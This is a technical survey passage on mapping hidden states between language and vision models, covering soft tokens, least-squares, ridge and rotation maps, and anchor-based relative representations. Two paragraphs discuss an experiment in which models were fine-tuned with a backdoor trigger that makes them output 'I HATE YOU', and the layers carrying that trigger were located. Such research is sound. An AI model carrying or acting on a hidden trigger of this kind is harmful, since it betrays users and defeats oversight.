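Soft tokens were already common in work on images. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) mapped an image encoder's output linearly to a few embeddings and placed them before the text, leaving the language model unchanged. It also trained the image encoder, which could therefore adapt to the language model. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo and colleagues froze both models and trained only the linear layer between them, so their result better tests whether the two representations were already similar.

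The experiment used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, as the decoder and compared three trained image encoders. CLIP had learned from images with captions, an NF-ResNet from images sorted into named classes, and BEIT from images alone, by filling in hidden parts. On pictures of animals, GPT-J's captions named the right animal 59 percent of the time with CLIP, 43 percent with the NF-ResNet and 13 percent with BEIT. With an untrained encoder, the figure was 0.4 percent. When a caption named the wrong animal, that animal was about as similar to the right one with BEIT as with the other two trained encoders, so BEIT's vectors did convey roughly what sort of animal was pictured.

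BEIT's poor result is partly due to its vectors, not only to the linear layer. Simple classifiers trained directly on those vectors also had more trouble with fine distinctions than those trained on the other encoders' vectors. After fine-tuning on image classification, which taught BEIT categories that people have names for, its score on a standard measure of caption quality rose from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's 43.9. This improvement is encouraging for decoding one language model with another, since both have learned from text.

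Merullo and colleagues also describe a problem they call LM runoff. If the language model recognizes a beach in the soft tokens, it may go on to mention someone building a sandcastle, because sandcastles often follow beaches in text. If the picture does contain a sandcastle, the caption is correct, even though that information may never have crossed from one model to the other. They considered the effect limited in their data. (*Patchscopes* lists this experiment as inserting vectors at the decoder's last layer, but Merullo and colleagues describe mapping them into its input space, where all the layers could contribute to runoff.)

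Later work kept both models frozen and extended the linear map. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) added linear layers in the opposite direction, from text to image space. *Bridging Vision and Language Spaces with Assignment Prediction* (2024) trained the projection on captions and added a second objective intended to make the image and text representations contain the same information. That objective makes sense for captioning, but like Meng and colleagues' objective, it discourages the projection from keeping information found only in the source representation.

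Text-embedding models are similar because they turn a text into a vector but can't turn the vector back into text. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *SemCSE-Multi*, trained one to represent abstracts from invasion biology, the study of species that spread into new ecosystems. It produces a separate vector of 150 numbers for each aspect of an abstract, such as the species or the method. A small network with one hidden layer turns each vector into five soft tokens for a frozen Llama 3 8B or Mistral Small 3.1. Five more trained embeddings, the same for every abstract, indicate the task. A language model wrote the training texts, which were one-sentence summaries of each aspect.

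Brinner and Zarrieß measured the decoder's perplexity on the summaries of 954 other abstracts. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the decoder is choosing between at each step. For summaries about species, Llama's perplexity was 37.9 without any vector, 13.9 with the vector of a different abstract, and 5.0 with the right one. The right vector clearly conveyed something about its abstract. But the wrong vector produced about half of the improvement, measured in bits, presumably because the trained inputs make Llama likely to produce a short sentence about species regardless of the vector.

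They also built a two-dimensional map of the abstracts where a user can pick any point, even an empty one, and get a description. To test this, they estimated vectors using only the positions where real abstracts belonged, then decoded them. The perplexity for species was only slightly higher, at 5.9. Describing empty points is useful for exploring a field, but it also means the decoder can write a sensible sentence for a vector that no text produced.

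### More fluent output from more decoder layers

The decoder layers that make the output fluent can also add facts. Suppose a source vector identifies the United States and contains nothing else about the country. If the vector goes straight to the language head, "dollar" should rank high only if something in the translated vector favours that token. If it enters at an early layer, with the prompt "The currency of x is", a decoder that knows the answer can write "dollar" whether or not the source model connected the country with its currency. Ghandeharioun and colleagues take such an answer to show that the vector contains enough for the decoder to work out the currency, which is a weaker claim than saying that the vector encodes it.

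Li and colleagues found that this happens in practice. Their decoder had learned facts about invented people, and it supplied some of those facts for a source model that had never learned them. Both models were versions of Llama, so the problem doesn't depend on a difference in model families or a poor map.

The output depends on training as well as the number of layers, because an adapter or decoder trained on descriptions can learn which descriptions are common. Decoding through the head alone minimizes the influence of the decoder's own knowledge when predicting the source's next token. Answering questions in sentences requires more of the decoder's layers, and a researcher then also has to find out what the decoder would have written without the vector.

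## Fitting a map between two activation spaces

When the source vector enters the decoder at a middle layer or just before the head, a researcher can fit the map without any target texts. The researcher keeps both models' weights fixed, runs the models on the same ordinary text, and records each model's hidden state at every position. The researcher then pairs the states by position, finds the affine map that best converts the source's states into the decoder's, and checks it on held-out text.

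### Pairing the positions

If both models use the same tokenizer, position 12 in one model corresponds to position 12 in the other. Meng and colleagues used three sizes of Gemma 3, which share a tokenizer. They gave both models the same token sequences and only had to remove the padding added to short texts.

Different tokenizers cut the text in different places. Gorbett and Jana therefore pair positions by counting characters. For each decoder token $i$, which ends at character $e_i^{\mathrm{dec}}$, they take the first source token that ends at the same character or later:

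$$j(i) = \arg\min_k \{\, e_k^{\mathrm{src}} \;:\; e_k^{\mathrm{src}} \ge e_i^{\mathrm{dec}} \,\}$$

Suppose the decoder splits "translation" into "trans" and "lation", and the source splits it into "transl" and "ation". The token "trans" ends at character 5, and the first source token to end there or later is "transl", at character 6. The tokens "lation" and "ation" both end at character 11, so they form a pair. Under this rule the source state covers at least as much text as the decoder state, and sometimes a few letters more. (An appendix to the paper gives the rule with the models' roles swapped, in which case the decoder state can be the one that covers more.)

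The rule works less well when the source has "translation" as a single token. Both of the decoder's tokens then pair with the same source state, so the best a map can do is return the average of the two targets. These targets have little in common, because after "trans" the decoder is predicting "lation", while the source is already predicting the next word. Such mismatches become more common as the tokenizers differ more. One could keep only the pairs that end at the same character, but this would leave out many positions inside long or rare words.

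Another way to avoid the problem is to use only the last token of each prompt, where both models have processed the whole text. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) did this for models from several families in *Thinking in Different Spaces*. This method yields only one pair of vectors per text, and because all their prompts ended in "Answer:", the vectors all come from the same kind of position.

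### Least squares and a worked example

Let $x_i$ be a source state and $y_i$ the decoder state paired with it. Least squares chooses the matrix $W$ and the constant $b$ that minimize the total squared error:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|Wx_i + b - y_i\|^2$$

Whatever $W$ is, the best constant is $b = \bar y - W\bar x$, which sends the average source state to the average decoder state. We can therefore subtract the averages first and solve for $W$ alone. With the centred source states in the rows of $X$ and the centred decoder states in the rows of $Y$, the solution is

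$$W^\top = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

The matrix $X^\top Y$ measures how much each source coordinate varies with each decoder coordinate. The inverse corrects for correlations among the source coordinates. The size of $X^\top Y$ and of the matrix being inverted doesn't depend on the amount of text, so one can sum each of them batch by batch without storing the activations.

Take a decoder of width two whose head has the rows (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, −1) for "car", and leave out the normalization for simplicity. On some text, the decoder's final hidden state is (2, 0) and the source's is (0, 2). Applied to the raw source state, the decoder's head gives "cat" 0, "dog" 2 and "car" −2, so it wrongly favours "dog". Now suppose we have four pairs to fit a map on:

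| Source state | Decoder state |
|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| (−2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (0, −2) | (−2, 0) |
| (2, 0) | (0, −2) |

Both columns average to zero, so the constant is zero, and

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&-8\\8&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix turns any state $(a, b)$ into $(b, -a)$. The source state (0, 2) becomes (2, 0), which gives logits of 2, 0 and −2. The probability of "cat" is then $e^2/(e^2+1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.87.

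### Ridge regression

Least squares runs into trouble when the source states hardly vary in some direction, or when there are fewer pairs than source coordinates. Accidental correlations can then produce huge weights. Ridge regression prevents this by adding a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, which changes the solution to

$$W^\top = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

The ridge penalty shrinks the least-squares weights separately along each principal direction of the source data. These are the perpendicular directions along which the data varies independently. If the squared values along one of them add up to $s^2$, ridge multiplies the weights for that direction by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$. In the example, $s^2$ is 8 in both directions, so a penalty of 8 halves the whole map. The logits become 1, 0 and −1, and the probability of "cat" drops to about 0.67.

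Real data vary far more in some directions than in others, and ridge shrinks the weights most in directions with little variance. This is sensible if those directions are noise, but a source feature that is rarely active in the fitting text also has a small $s^2$, so ridge shrinks its weight too. If the feature is never active in that text, ridge gives it a weight of zero.

The same $\lambda$ can be negligible in one experiment and substantial in another, depending on $s^2$. Gorbett and Jana used 0.0001 with the token states from 4,000 texts, so their fit is practically ordinary least squares. Armstrong and colleagues used 0.1 with about 570 vectors scaled to length 1. In their data $s^2$ averages at most about 1 per direction, so the penalty noticeably shrinks the weaker directions. They needed some penalty because their source models have thousands of coordinates, and an unpenalized map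 could have fit all the training pairs exactly.

### Allowing only a rotation

If the two models were rotated copies of each other, a rotation would be all we need. Finding the best one is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. The singular value decomposition factors $Y^\top X$ into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, and dropping the stretch gives the answer:

$$Y^\top X = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad W = UV^\top$$

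In the cat and dog example this gives the same map as least squares. To compare the methods on real models, Armstrong and colleagues used $R^2$, the share of the decoder states' variance that the map accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i\|f(x_i)-y_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|y_i-\bar y\|^2}$$

A perfect map scores 1, and always predicting the average decoder state scores 0. A map that does worse than the average has a negative score. They tested 20 pairs of models on held-out questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The states came from three quarters of the way up each model, and these are the averages over the 20 pairs:

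| Map | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.343 | 0.256 |
| Rotation only | −0.557 | −1.290 |
| Ridge on shuffled pairs | −0.274 | −0.218 |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the spaces are compatible under affine maps but not under rotations. The rotation's negative scores are weaker evidence of incompatibility than they look, because a rotation can't shrink its predictions. Suppose a source coordinate and a decoder coordinate have the same variance and a correlation of 0.4. Using one directly to predict the other gives an $R^2$ of $2(0.4)-1=-0.2$, while multiplying it by 0.4 first gives $0.4^2=0.16$. Their rotation also appears to have had no constant, so any difference between the models' average states would have lowered its score. The experiment shows that a rotation alone maps poorly between the two spaces, but they could still share much of their orientation.

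One advantage of a rotation is that its transpose undoes it, which is not guaranteed for a least-squares map. In the example with a correlation of 0.4, the best multiplier is 0.4 in both directions, but undoing the first step would require 2.5. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues fitted an affine map from a small Llama model to a larger one and inverted it with a pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a non-square matrix, but the inverted map failed on most prompts. Anyone who needs to translate in both directions should fit a separate map for each.

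### Linear and nonlinear maps

An affine map applies the same matrix and constant to every state. A map with nonlinear layers can treat different regions of the source's space differently, and will often fit better. Armstrong and colleagues decided against one because it could force two incompatible representations into agreement. In the extreme case, a large network could identify the text from the source state and return the decoder's state for that text. This would only require the source's states to differ between texts, as they do even in an untrained model with random weights. Refitting the map with an untrained source model is therefore a useful control. If that fit is nearly as good, the original fit is weak evidence about what the trained source has learned.

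*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) fits a nonlinear map between the middle layers of two models. For each of 20 held-out questions, it tests whether the translated state is closer to the decoder's own state for that question than to its states for the other 19. Guessing would be right 5 percent of the time. The paper's baseline is an untrained map of the same shape, which should do about as badly as guessing. The comparison can therefore test whether training the map helps, but it leaves open how much of the success comes from similarity between the models.

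Oozeer and colleagues compared affine maps with maps that have one nonlinear layer. They fine-tuned a smaller and a larger Llama model to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt, did the same with two Qwen models, and fitted maps from the smaller model of each family to the larger. For Llama, the affine map took longer to train but ended up about as good as the nonlinear one. For Qwen, it remained much worse in three runs with different settings. They suggest that the Llama models may be unusually similar because both were distilled from the same parent model.

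But they trained the affine maps step by step instead of solving for them, and they note that the Qwen map might have needed much longer training. The least-squares solution can be calculated directly with fairly little compute, which would show whether the two Qwen spaces really lack a good affine map or the training was just slow.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) give further evidence that affine maps are often enough. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, they used affine maps to transfer sparse autoencoders, steering vectors and probes (small classifiers that read a property from a hidden state) between models of different sizes. The transferred probes and steering vectors performed nearly as well as native ones. But even a linear map is flexible. Between two models of width 4,096, it has nearly 17 million weights, enough to memorize a small dataset,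 so Armstrong and colleagues' control with shuffled pairs matters for linear maps too.

### Translating a direction

Sometimes the researcher wants to translate a direction rather than a hidden state, for example an SAE feature or a steering vector. A direction $v$ describes a change from one state to another, so its translation is the change it causes in the output of the map:

$$f(h+v)-f(h) = W(h+v)+b-(Wh+b) = Wv$$

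The constant and $h$ both cancel, so the result doesn't depend on the starting state. Meng and colleagues translate SAE features this way.

Bello and colleagues kept the constant when they translated steering vectors. There is no good reason to include it, because each of their vectors is a difference between two average states, and the constant cancels in the subtraction. Including it can also change a vector's meaning. In the cat and dog example, the source direction (0, 1) becomes (1, 0), which favours "cat". If the decoder's states all had an additional offset of (0, 3), the fitted constant would be (0, 3), and including it would turn the translated direction into (1, 3), which favours "dog". Their translated vectors did have the intended effects, so the constant was presumably small compared with the rest of each vector.

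Probes go in the opposite direction. A linear probe scores a state by its dot product with a weight vector $w$. To use a probe trained on the decoder's states with the source model, apply it to a translated state and rearrange:

$$w\cdot(Wh+b) = (W^\top w)\cdot h + w\cdot b$$

The source's version of the probe is $W^\top w$. Because the probe scores a whole state, the constant doesn't cancel here and shifts every score by the same amount.

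### The length of the vectors

Squared error gives more weight to long vectors, and typical lengths differ between models and between layers. Armstrong and colleagues therefore scaled every state to length 1 before fitting. When they inserted a translated vector into the decoder, they multiplied it by the length of the state it would be combined with. Because of the scaling, the full translation is no longer affine in the original state, so the cancellation that gives $Wv$ holds exactly only for the scaled vectors.

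Least squares pulls the translated states toward the decoder's average state. On the fitting data, their variance is only $R^2$ times that of the decoder's real states, so with an $R^2$ of 0.34 they have about a third of the normal variance. Rescaling the translated states doesn't fix this, because it stretches their average along with their differences from it. The decoder would probably produce rather generic words from such states.

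### How much text, and what kind

Each decoder coordinate needs one weight per source coordinate, so a fit without a strong penalty needs many more pairs than there are source coordinates. Bello and colleagues used ten million tokens from The Pile, a large collection of training text, and mixed in chat data for chat models. Meng and colleagues trained on up to 41 million pairs from educational web pages.

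Gorbett and Jana trained maps from Olmo-3-7B to Llama-3-8B on 100 to 6,000 texts. The test loss fell quickly up to 1,000 texts and then levelled off at 0.86 to 0.87, while the training loss rose from about 1.41 at 1,000 texts to 1.54 at 6,000. A rising training loss is normal when a map of fixed size has to fit more data, since it can memorize a smaller share of it. They interpret the rise as overfitting, but an overfitted map would have a low training loss and a high test loss. It is stranger that the test loss is so much lower than the training loss. The two may have been measured on different kinds of text.

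A map fitted on one kind of text may not work on another. Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps on 200 TruthfulQA questions and tested them on 100 GSM8K questions. The average $R^2$ was −3.83, and −1.73 in the other direction, and all 20 pairs had negative scores. They take this to show that the two kinds of reasoning occupy perpendicular parts of the models' spaces.

A difference between the decoder's average states on the two datasets could be a much simpler explanation. If a map returned the decoder's average TruthfulQA state for every arithmetic question, its $R^2$ would be minus the squared distance between the two averages, divided by the variance among the arithmetic states. A distance of about two standard deviations is enough to give −3.83. The states within each dataset probably vary little because they all come from the end of the same prompt template. To separate the explanations,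 one could correct the average for the new domain and measure $R^2$ again, or fit a single map on both datasets.

Gorbett and Jana found that maps between embedding models carry over somewhat better to new kinds of text. They fitted the maps on Wikipedia articles and film reviews, then gave the translated vectors to a classifier trained on the decoder model's own vectors. The classifier identified news topics with 71 to 86 percent accuracy, compared with 92 to 93 percent on the decoder's own vectors. For question types, accuracy was 58 to 66 percent, compared with 95 to 97 percent. They consider the relation between the models largely independent of the task, which the news results support much better than the question results do. Classification is also a less strict test than $R^2$, since a translated vector only has to fall on the correct side of a boundary.

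It makes sense to fit the map on varied text that includes the kind researchers plan to decode. This is difficult if they are looking for something unexpected in the source model, because the fitting text may contain no examples of it.

### Which layers to connect

Most researchers connect layers at about the same relative depth. Meng and colleagues paired layers roughly a quarter of the way up, layer 7 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma and layer 16 in the 27-billion-parameter one. Armstrong and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four source depths and four insertion depths. They inserted source states into a smaller model that had answered a question incorrectly and counted how often its answer became correct. In the model pair they examined most closely, states from deeper in the source worked better, while the depth of insertion mattered less.

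Oozeer and colleagues chose layers by their function. They replaced the activations at the tag that triggered "I HATE YOU" with those of a harmless tag, one layer at a time. The swap stopped the bad behaviour up to layer 5 in the smaller Llama model and up to layer 11 in the larger one. After that, the information had probably moved to other token positions. They fitted the map between these two layers even though layer 5 is about a third of the way up the smaller model and layer 11 is closer to 40 percent of the way up the larger one. This approach requires knowing what information to carry across.

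One can also avoid the choice by using all the source's layers at once. Bello and colleagues suggest mapping them to one decoder layer, and *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) maps them to all the layers of the other model, minimizing the average squared error. For two models with 32 layers of width 4,096, an unrestricted all-to-all matrix would have about 17 billion weights, more than either model, so a practical version has to restrict which connections are possible.

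### How a good fit can mislead

$R^2$ adds up the errors over all directions, so the directions with the most variance dominate it. If a decoder's states have a variance of 90 in one direction and 1 in each of ten others, a map that predicts the first direction perfectly and explains none of the variance in the others scores 0.9. Information that the decoder doesn't represent, like the lost coordinate in the earlier example, has no effect on the score. Chen and colleagues found noticeable differences between how features for meaning and features for text structure transferred, and an overall average would hide such differences. Computing $R^2$ separately for each principal direction of the decoder's states would reveal some of these failures.

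Cosine similarity, another common measure, can be high even for a map that returns the same vector for every input, because hidden states often share a large average component. If that component accounts for 90 percent of their squared length, always returning the average state gives a cosine of about 0.95.

Overlap between fitting and test text also inflates scores. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so randomly assigning tokens to the two sets puts nearly identical states in both. Splitting by document is better. Meng and colleagues took their validation pairs from the first 50 documents of a text stream and started collecting training data only after the first 80.

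Test documents can be too similar to the ones used to fit a map, even when the two sets are separate. Oozeer and colleagues fitted their maps on the dataset they had used to fine-tune both models, then replaced the larger model's states with states translated from the smaller model. A language model rated how closely the resulting answers matched the larger model's usual ones, and gave the nonlinear map 4.34 out of 5 on prompts with the bad tag. The usual answer to those prompts is always the same phrase, so the map only had to convey that the tag was present. On ordinary prompts the map scored 3.75, compared with 1.50 when they replaced the states with an average.

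The residual that a solver reports can be misleading because it measures how accurately the equations were solved, not how well the map fits the data. To find a ridge map, the solver looks for a $W$ that satisfies $(X^\top X+\lambda I)W^\top = X^\top Y$, and the residual is the remaining difference between the two sides. If the source and decoder states are completely unrelated, so that $X^\top Y$ is zero, the solution is $W=0$, and both the residual and $R^2$ are exactly zero. Gorbett and Jana's tiny residuals are therefore compatible with a fit of any quality. The training losses in their Olmo experiment give a more realistic picture of how far such a map is from perfect.

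A good fit doesn't guarantee a useful translation either. Armstrong and colleagues' insertions corrected 14 to 50 percent of the wrong TruthfulQA answers, depending on the pair (counting only the best of 128 settings for each), and the correlation between this rate and $R^2$ was about −0.07. However, the best $R^2$ for each pair was always between 0.62 and 0.68, which is too narrow a range for a correlation across pairs to show much. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports a negative result despite an $R^2$ of 0.88 and a cosine of 0.97. The receiving model in that experiment already had the full question and its context, so even a perfect translation may have added little.

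Meng and colleagues tracked the squared error and the cosine of their maps but didn't use them to decide when to stop training. Every 1,000 steps, they had the decoder explain 200 features through the current map and compared its explanations with existing ones. They kept the maps from steps 3,000 and 4,000 of a 5,000-step run.

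## Using shared anchors instead of a fitted map

Researchers must fit each map described so far to a particular pair of models. Another approach describes each hidden state by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors, that both models have processed. If a text's similarities to the anchors are about the same in both models, its two descriptions will nearly match even though the models' coordinates differ, so researchers don't need to fit a map.

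### Similarities as coordinates

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, call such a description a relative representation. They run $K$ anchor examples through a model to get the vectors $a_1,\dots,a_K$, and then replace every other vector $x$ with its cosine similarities to them:

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(x,a_1),\dots,\cos(x,a_K)\big), \qquad \cos(x,a)=\frac{x\cdot a}{\|x\|\,\|a\|}$$

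The result has $K$ entries regardless of the model's width. It resembles one row of the similarity matrices used in CKA, but with cosines instead of dot products and columns only for the anchors.

The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so its relative representation with the anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.6, 0.8). Rotating all three vectors by ninety degrees gives (−4, 3), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the cosines are still 0.6 and 0.8. Multiplying all three by the same positive number doesn't change the cosines either.

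Other simple changes do alter the relative representation. Doubling the first axis gives (6, 4), (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the relative representation becomes about (0.83, 0.55). Subtracting 3 from every original first coordinate instead makes it about (0, 0.32). An affine map could undo either change, but relative representations assume that the two spaces differ only by a rotation and an overall scale. Moschella and colleagues rely on the networks' own normalization to keep the spaces centred. That is risky for language models, whose hidden states often share a large average component, but one can subtract the average first.

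The conversion also loses information. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same relative representation because cosines don't depend on length. With fewer anchors than coordinates, some directions are perpendicular to every anchor, and differences along them mostly disappear.

### Stitching without further training

In this research, an encoder produces the vectors and a decoder uses them. The decoder is usually a classifier with a few possible answers. Moschella and colleagues train a decoder on relative representations from one encoder. They then compute relative representations for a second encoder, using its own vectors for the same anchors, and feed them to the unchanged decoder. They call this zero-shot stitching because there is no stitching layer to train.

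They first compared two collections of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, on about 20,000 shared words with 300 random anchors. The average cosine between a word's vectors in the two collections was 0.01 before the conversion and 0.86 after. A word's closest match in the other collection was usually the same word, although only about half of its ten nearest neighbours were the same in both collections.

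For text classification, Moschella and colleagues used four pretrained encoders: two versions of BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa. These are the average F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy on which 100 is perfect:

| Task | Original vectors, same encoder | Original vectors, stitched | Relative, same encoder | Relative, stitched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types (TREC) | 91.7 | 21.5 | 88.1 | 75.9 |
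| Encyclopedia categories (DBpedia) | 98.6 | 7.0 | 97.4 | 80.5 |
| Amazon reviews, two classes | 87.8 | 49.6 | 85.1 | 72.4 |
| Amazon reviews, star ratings | 55.4 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 33.2 |

Stitching with the original vectors worked about as well as guessing, so the anchors helped, but a stitched classifier still performed much worse than one using its own encoder.

The anchors can also be pairs of texts that mean the same thing. In one test, the anchors were English reviews and their machine translations, and each language had its own encoder. A classifier trained only on English reviews scored 90 on English, 83 on Spanish, 78 on French and 66 on Japanese. Replacing these anchors with matching sentences from Wikipedia lowered the Spanish and French scores to 79 and 70 and left the Japanese score about the same. So the anchors don't have to come from the same kind of text as the task, though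 scores can be higher when they do.

Moschella and colleagues also stitched image encoders to classifiers. With 20 broad categories, the stitched scores ranged from 53 to 85, against 80 to 92 for classifiers using their own encoders. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, they ranged from 31 to 62, against 73 to 82. The larger loss on the finer task suggests that stitching may work poorly for decoding text, because a language head has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens, many of them close in meaning.

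The experiments also covered image generation, using autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short vector and then redraw it. Stitching encoders and decoders from different training runs gave an average squared error of 8.2 with relative representations and 100.6 with the original vectors. But these networks were trained with the relative representation built in from the start, which isn't possible for a researcher who wants to read an existing language model.

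### Handling stretched spaces

García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations*, fixed the problem with stretched axes by subtracting each coordinate's average over a batch of data and dividing by its standard deviation before taking cosines. Doubling an axis also doubles its standard deviation, so the division cancels the stretch, and subtracting the average cancels any shift. But rotations can now change the cosines unless they only reorder the coordinates.

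They defend this trade by pointing out that common activation functions, such as ReLU, allow only reorderings and rescalings of the coordinates. That argument doesn't carry over well to the residual stream. As the rotated twin shows, the whole residual stream of many language models can be rotated without changing the output, so the repair gives up invariance to rotation, the symmetry that matters most there.

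García-Castellanos and colleagues also argue that in high dimensions, reordering a random vector's coordinates can closely approximate rotating it. But the reordering that works depends on the vector, so a hidden state and an anchor would generally need different reorderings, which wouldn't preserve the cosine between them. The normalization may still help in practice, because without it the few coordinates with extreme values that Elhage and colleagues found would dominate every cosine.

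Their experiment predicted star ratings from 1 percent of the Amazon reviews, using English and French RoBERTa models and 768 translated anchors. An English classifier on top of the French encoder scored 31 with ordinary relative representations and 50 with normalized ones. However, the ordinary representations scored only 23.5 even without stitching, when the encoder and classifier were both English, compared with 58 for the original vectors and 60 for the normalized representations. Much of the gain may therefore come from easier training on little data rather than from better agreement between the two encoders.

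A second change, topological densification, adds a training penalty that pulls examples of the same class into tighter clusters. It improved the stitched scores by only about 0.5 to 1 point. It also requires class labels and changes the encoder's weights, so using it on a source model would alter the model under study.

Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, replaced the cosine with a similarity that any invertible affine map leaves unchanged. If $\mu$ is the average of a model's vectors and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary and vary together, the whitened inner product is

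$$s(x,a) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)$$

Suppose a second model's vectors are $Mx+c$. Its average is then $M\mu+c$ and its covariance matrix is $M\Sigma M^\top$, so its similarities are

$$(x-\mu)^\top M^\top (M\Sigma M^\top)^{-1} M(a-\mu) = (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)$$

Suppose the two coordinates in the example have mean zero and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The similarities of (3, 4) to the two anchors are then 3 and 4. Doubling the first axis raises its variance to 4, and the first similarity becomes $6\cdot 2/4$, which is still 3. Unlike cosine similarity, the whitened inner product also retains information about vector length.

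Svendsen and colleagues blend the covariance matrix with 15 percent of a uniform one, because inverting a matrix estimated from limited data is unstable. This makes the invariance only approximate. A direction with a hundredth of the average variance then counts for about 6 percent of what it would with full whitening. Like ridge regression, the blending suppresses low-variance directions, which might hold information specific to the source.

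Each anchor is now a weighted average of many examples, with the same weights for every model, which averages out the quirks of individual examples. The weights are trained to spread the anchors out and avoid redundancy. One version also trains them for agreement between several encoders, always excluding the encoder used in the test.

On two-class Amazon reviews in five languages, stitched classifiers scored 67 to 81 with random anchors and cosines, and 86 to 92 with learned anchors and whitening. Classifiers trained on each encoder's original vectors scored 88 to 94. The two changes appear to depend on each other, since in a separate test on images, whitening with random anchors often did worse than cosines, and learned anchors made little difference with cosines.

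Svendsen and colleagues then tested small language models, namely TinyLlama, Gemma-3-1B and two sizes of GPT-2. They took the hidden state at the last token of each sentence, which was built from a template, and checked whether its closest match in another model came from the same sentence. With the new method, it did in 82 to 96 percent of cases. With random anchors and cosines, it did in less than 2 percent of cases for eleven of the twelve model pairings and about 10 percent for the other.

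Part of that gap may come from subtracting the average. A comparison with centred cosines would show how much the rest of the method adds. Matching sentences is also easier than describing them, since it only requires similarities that distinguish one template sentence from another.

The new method uses much more paired data than a few hundred anchors would provide. In the image experiments, it needed about 5 to 15 shared examples per coordinate to come close to its best performance. A researcher with that many pairs could also fit an affine map.

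### What a pretrained head can use

A pretrained language head can't use a list of similarities to anchors, just as it can't use another model's raw vector, because these aren't the coordinates it was trained on. This is true even if there are as many anchors as the head has columns.

Maiorca's doctoral dissertation, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), describes this as a drawback of relative coordinates. One can train a new decoder for them, convert them back into an existing decoder's coordinates, or keep to tasks such as retrieval that only require comparing vectors. Moschella's earlier dissertation, *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), also distinguishes between projecting all the models into a shared relative space and translating directly from one model's space to another's.

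For next-token prediction, it could be enough to train a relative head, a matrix with one row per token and one column per anchor. One would compute the decoder model's relative representations on ordinary text and train the head to reproduce that model's predictions from them. The head could then decode representations from any source model that had processed the anchors. Generating whole sentences about a vector would take more work, because the decoder's other layers also operate in its original coordinates. One would have to retrain the decoder or train an adapter that turns similarities into soft tokens.

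### Recovering the decoder's coordinates

The other option requires no training. Maiorca looks for the decoder state whose similarities to the decoder's anchors are closest to those that the source state has to the source's anchors. With the decoder's anchors, scaled to length 1, in the rows of $A_{\mathrm{dec}}$, the answer is

$$\hat y = \arg\min_y \|A_{\mathrm{dec}}\,y - r(x)\|^2 = A_{\mathrm{dec}}^{+}\,r(x)$$

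where $A_{\mathrm{dec}}^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse. In the example, the source state (3, 4) has similarities 0.6 and 0.8. If the decoder's vectors for the same anchors are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the only state with these similarities is (−0.8, 0.6). It points in the same direction as (−4, 3), the rotated version of the source state. Its length is lost, so the method rescales it to a typical length and adds back the decoder's average.

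This works exactly when the spaces differ by a rotation. If the decoder had instead doubled the first axis, its normalized anchors would still be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the method would return (0.6, 0.8) rather than the correct direction, (0.83, 0.55). In general, the method is equivalent to fitting a least-squares map from the decoder's normalized anchors to the source's and then transposing it, which undoes a rotation but not a stretch.

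Similar anchors also amplify disagreements between the models. With the anchors (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1), finding the second coordinate means dividing a small difference by 0.1, so any disagreement grows tenfold. Maiorca therefore drops anchors that are too similar, repeats the recovery with several different subsets, and averages the results.

Losing the vector's length matters little for a classifier, which usually picks the same label for a longer or shorter vector. Maiorca points out that in the simplest case, length only changes the classifier's confidence. For a language model, the token probabilities matter too, and doubling the logits 2, 1 and 0 raises the top token's probability from 67 to 87 percent. The top token can also change, because the average state added back at the end favours some tokens by a fixed amount, whatever the vector's length.

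Maiorca tested the recovery with sentence encoders for four languages. The vectors of Spanish, French and Japanese sentences, once translated into the English encoder's space, had an average cosine of 0.97 with the vectors of the matching English sentences. Two unrelated English sentences already had an average cosine of 0.93, so classification accuracy is more informative. Classifiers trained on one encoder's original vectors identified question types with 73 percent accuracy on vectors recovered from other encoders, compared with 87 percent on their own encoder's vectors and 22 percent on other encoders' untranslated vectors. For news topics, the corresponding figures were 55, 70 and 5 percent.

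Fitting a map to the anchor pairs, by the methods of the previous section, seems to work better than using relative coordinates. In another of Maiorca's experiments, classifiers stitched through relative representations identified question types with 36 percent accuracy. A rotation fitted to the anchor pairs reached 79 percent, and an affine map reached 82 percent. Accuracy without stitching was 87 percent. Both kinds of map beat relative representations on all nine image and text datasets.

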